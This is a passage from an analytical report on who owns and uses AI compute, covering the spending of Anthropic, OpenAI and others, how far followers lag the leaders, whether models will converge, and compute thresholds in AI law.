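4.98 million H100e owned × 69% running × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Cloud customers also use DeepMind's models, so Epoch guessed that these models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. The share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds, so OpenAI's apparent lead is far from certain. Epoch's estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess, that recommendation systems use about half of the company's AI chips.

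Some inference is also hard to assign to one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch leaves the machines it uses for this out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by up to 25%. Epoch does count the machines on which cloud companies serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them.

The ranking can change quickly at recent growth rates. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025 alone, Anthropic's compute grew nearly sixfold, from about 209,000 H100 equivalents, and DeepMind's grew just under fourfold.

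### Spending in 2026

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending is better documented because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion in 2026, or 58% of OpenAI's planned total.

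In August 2025, long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. At those prices, $40 billion a year would rent 2.9 to 3.5 million H100e. Rental prices have since risen, by about 30% in the first part of 2026, so Anthropic was probably using between 2 and 3 million H100e in the third quarter. Some analysts expected it to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would be at least 5 million H100e at typical efficiency. Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for that much only if its average price were below $1 per H100e-hour.

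The accounts also show roughly what the compute was used for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of its first-half total on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference. Anthropic had less capacity than its customers wanted, so the shortage partly explains the share it spent on serving them.

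Anthropic's long-term commitments are much larger than its current spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts them at about $895 billion, including $161 billion for leased equipment from Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion for Amazon. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites two lower totals, Reuters' figure of at least $518 billion, which came from an earlier confidential prospectus, and MarketWatch's $807 billion, which combined fixed commitments with possible spending.

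Only about $70 billion of the $895 billion falls due within 12 months, and the payments continue until 2045. That $70 billion is 1.75 times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter, but that spending has been growing fourfold a year. To keep growing that fast, the company would have to buy a lot of capacity at short notice. It bought $5 billion worth this way in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) describes this as a main cause of that quarter's operating loss.

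### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, but a list of owners still shows those chips under SpaceX. If Anthropic had already been using Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025, it would have had the use of about 1.5 million H100e and SpaceXAI about 315,000. Anthropic would then have had almost five times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, instead of twice as much.

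PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for more than 220,000 GPUs and over 300 megawatts. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour, around four times the 2025 rate for long contracts. Google rents about 110,000 SpaceX GPUs for $920 million a month, or about $4.60 per H100e-hour if they are all Blackwell chips. SpaceX therefore seems to charge a high price for capacity that is available immediately.

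The rent has led to some exaggerated claims about SpaceX's profits. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the first two groups of machines at Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build, and that SpaceX could recover the investment in less than a month. At that price, 430 megawatts would cost about $1.2 billion. But a complete AI data centre costs about $38 million per megawatt in Epoch's cost model, mostly for chips, so the $2.7 million figure almost certainly excludes them. With chips, the same capacity would cost about $16 billion, or 13 months' rent.

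It is less clear how long Anthropic can count on the machines. According to Devtake (2026), a small technology site relaying an Axios report, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The later figure of up to $120.5 billion is far above the roughly $45 billion that the original rent would cost over three years, so the companies have probably extended or enlarged the deal.

### Owners and countries

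Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, with its own TPUs providing the equivalent of nearly 4 million. It also estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is more concentrated than use because these companies rent much of their capacity to others.

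Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company and does not track which country a chip is in. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Europe counts as American by this measure, although European law applies there too.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or about 1 million H100e. China's industry ministry counted 1,590 exaFLOP/s of AI capacity at the end of 2025, which would be about 1.6 million H100e. Smuggled chips, which Epoch leaves out, may explain part of the gap. One study that Epoch cites estimated that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced NVIDIA chips into China in 2024. Chinese developers also rent machines abroad, which neither figure includes.

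China has a higher share in surveys of large systems by location. In early 2025, Pilz and colleagues found about 75% of the computing power in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China, although the dataset covered only a small part of the world's capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) likewise state in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

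Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its leading chip, in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies (pieces of silicon) for all its AI chips. A 910C contains two dies and has about 0.8 times the 16-bit speed of an H100. If all 1.6 million dies performed as well as those in the 910C, the year's output would equal about 640,000 H100e. Broadcom shipped three times that much capacity in Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

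Governments can also cut off access to finished models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning. Renting computers in their own countries would not have helped, because they had no copy of the models to run.

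### The cost of a frontier run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) spreads the price of the chips over their working life and charges each training run for the time it used them. By this method, training GPT-4 cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, though buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The cost of the most expensive runs, calculated the same way, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The paper projects that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

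Later estimates suggest slightly faster growth. The $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is about 12 times the figure for GPT-4, or growth of 2.9 times a year. At the original rate of 2.4 times a year, a training run would have passed $1 billion by mid-2026, though no developer has published a figure to confirm this.

The purchase price matters more to a newcomer, because a company that wants its own machine has to pay for it before the first run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the price of the hardware for the largest run had tripled each year, and extrapolated that trend to $200 billion in 2030, with low and high scenarios of $30 billion and $1 trillion. A newcomer can rent instead, but computing power is still in short supply because owners have already promised much of their future capacity to a few large customers.

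### Why scale could concentrate capability

If more compute gives better models, and the largest runs soon cost billions, only a few organisations can build the best models. Those organisations may also become harder to catch, because a better model brings in more money to build the next one. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a competitor that decides to expand today has to wait or pay short-notice prices.

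Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that nearly all countries can realistically run AI models on their own machines and control their own data, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

The advantage depends on customers continuing to buy more. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell back to about $1.70 in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that the company's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover its commitments. A leader that overestimates demand could sign contracts it can't afford, and a smaller competitor could then rent the surplus chips cheaply.

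### Reaching the same level later

Gains in algorithmic efficiency work against concentration. If efficiency triples each year, matching GPT-4 in December 2026 would take about 3.4×10^23 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-3 used. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would cost about half a million dollars, compared with $30 million without those gains. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the rate of improvement. The cost would be over $3 million at 1.8-fold a year, the bottom of the range for pretraining, and about $35,000 at the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues found across benchmarks.

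A developer that reaches GPT-4's level today is still nearly four years behind. The time it takes a follower to match today's leading model is:

years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Here k is how many times more compute the leader has, and g is the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. If the follower's budget is fixed, g is about 4, because methods improve and chips get cheaper. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, like the leader's, g is 15.

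| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Fixed budget, years to match today's leader | Growing budget, years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

A follower with a growing budget always stays the same amount of time behind the leader. A follower with a fixed budget and a tenth of the leader's compute reaches today's frontier in 20 months, but by then the leader has nearly 90 times the follower's effective compute. Cheap models can therefore become very capable while falling further behind the best ones.

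#### How far behind the open models are

People usually cite open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as evidence that a lead doesn't last. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. By the formula, that delay means the leader has only about four times as much compute.

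The real resource gap is probably much larger. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, around a thirtieth of OpenAI's spending in that time. At that ratio, the formula gives a delay of about 15 months. Z.ai may have raised its spending since, and it can use methods that others have published. Some developers also train their models on the output of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has been trying to limit. This gives a follower some of the benefit of the leader's compute, but only after the leader has trained its model.

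A lag measured in months can also hide large differences on difficult tasks. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it scored 32% on a test of turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks.

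Kimi K3 finished one in ten attempts to break into a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert 20 hours. The strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten, but their safeguards were switched off for the test, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from them.

Running a model with freely available weights still requires expensive machines. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, so just holding them in memory takes 18 H100s. China's six leading AI companies are only a short time behind, but they earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

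### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap itself will eventually shrink. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times more each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Loss follows a scaling law from the Chinchilla research:

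L(C) = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The leader gets close to the irreducible loss of 1.7 sooner and then has little left to gain, while the small developer continues to improve. The gap is widest after 3.3 years, when both losses are falling equally fast. The starting budget doesn't affect that date. The table shows the formula's results if $1 initially buys 10^17 FLOP, as the paper assumes.

| Years | Leader's spending | Gap in loss | Tokens needed to tell the models apart |
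|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 22 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 30 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 80 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 220 |

By year 20 the leader would be spending about as much as the whole world produces in a year. Convergence doesn't depend on the leader spending that much. If it stopped increasing its spending, the gap would close faster.

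The last column shows how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need, on average, to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. This is the paper's own test of whether a gap matters. The amount grows as the models converge, but it is still only about a page after 20 years, so even a small difference per token can be easy to detect. When Gundlach and colleagues modelled tasks that need several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer.

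The date of the widest gap also depends on the scaling exponent. If the exponent is 0.057, the value the paper takes from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues, the gap would widen for nearly a decade.

A more serious problem is the assumption that better methods help small and large developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a small-scale rate of improvement of only 1.5-fold a year. If the small developer's methods improve at that rate, the gap after ten years is 0.25, larger than the original model's maximum. The gap still closes, but it takes decades.

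The paper has a stronger argument for people who only want to run a model. It assumes that a fixed price per token buys a model nine times larger each year, so users with small budgets soon get close to the best models. It compares models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best available and finds that their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test, have converged. But the test has a maximum score, so scores necessarily converge as models approach it. When models are compared by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seems steady or growing.

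Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to all the models learning to predict the same human text. They are unsure whether convergence would hold with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which can teach a model things people never wrote down, or in contests where a slightly better player usually wins.

### Many models above a line, few near the top

Counts of models also show that reaching a fixed level of training compute differs from staying at the front. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would pass that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

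The projection first calculates the size of each year's largest run from spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that smaller runs are distributed below the largest in roughly the same way as they have been since 2010, and draws a growing number of models from that distribution.

| Scenario | Above 10^26 FLOP by start of 2027 | By 2030 | Within tenfold of the largest run, in 2030 |
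|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | 56 |

The first two columns of numbers are running totals, and the last counts one year's models. In the median scenario, 162 notable models with known compute appear in 2030, and only 11 of them have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about average by then. The largest run would still use about a fifth of the compute used by all training runs combined.

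These counts leave out models that are not notable, so the true number at lower levels could be four times as high. They also count a base model and its later versions as one model. The forecast for 2027 is hard to check because developers have published little about their training compute since early 2025.

### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need special oversight, because a developer can estimate it before training ends and before anyone knows what the model can do.

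| Rule | Threshold | Status | First known model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | GPT-4, 2023 |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Grok 3, 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or a cluster of 100 exaFLOP/s | Revoked in January 2025 | Grok 3, a month after the revocation |

Under the EU's law, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. California's law counts the computing used for the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It requires developers to disclose information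 about their frontier models and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have further duties.

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million. These costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. In Epoch's median projection, the number of models covered by a 10^26 threshold would grow from a handful in 2025 to over 200 in 2030.

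A compute threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise about fivefold a year to keep up with the largest training runs. If it were meant to cover every model above a given level of capability, it would instead have to fall by a factor of about three each year as algorithms become more efficient, so no single threshold can do both for long. The EU and California can each revise their thresholds, but first they have to decide which of these purposes they want them to serve. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that limits on compute can keep a dangerous capability from spreading, and suggest that regulators may also need to consider data, algorithms and new research.

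The US order also failed to specify a precision for its cluster threshold, which was a theoretical peak speed. Meta's cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 had a dense 16-bit peak of 99 exaFLOP/s, just below the threshold of 100 exaFLOP/s, and a dense 8-bit peak twice as high. Reaching the threshold would take 5,000 Blackwell GPUs by their sparse 4-bit speed, or 40,000 by their dense 16-bit speed. A machine with exactly 100 exaFLOP/s at the precision used for training could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

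The cluster rule also applied to whoever acquired, developed or possessed the machine. If it had still been in force in 2026, SpaceX would have had to report Colossus 1, while Anthropic, as the tenant, would probably have had to report only the models it trained there.
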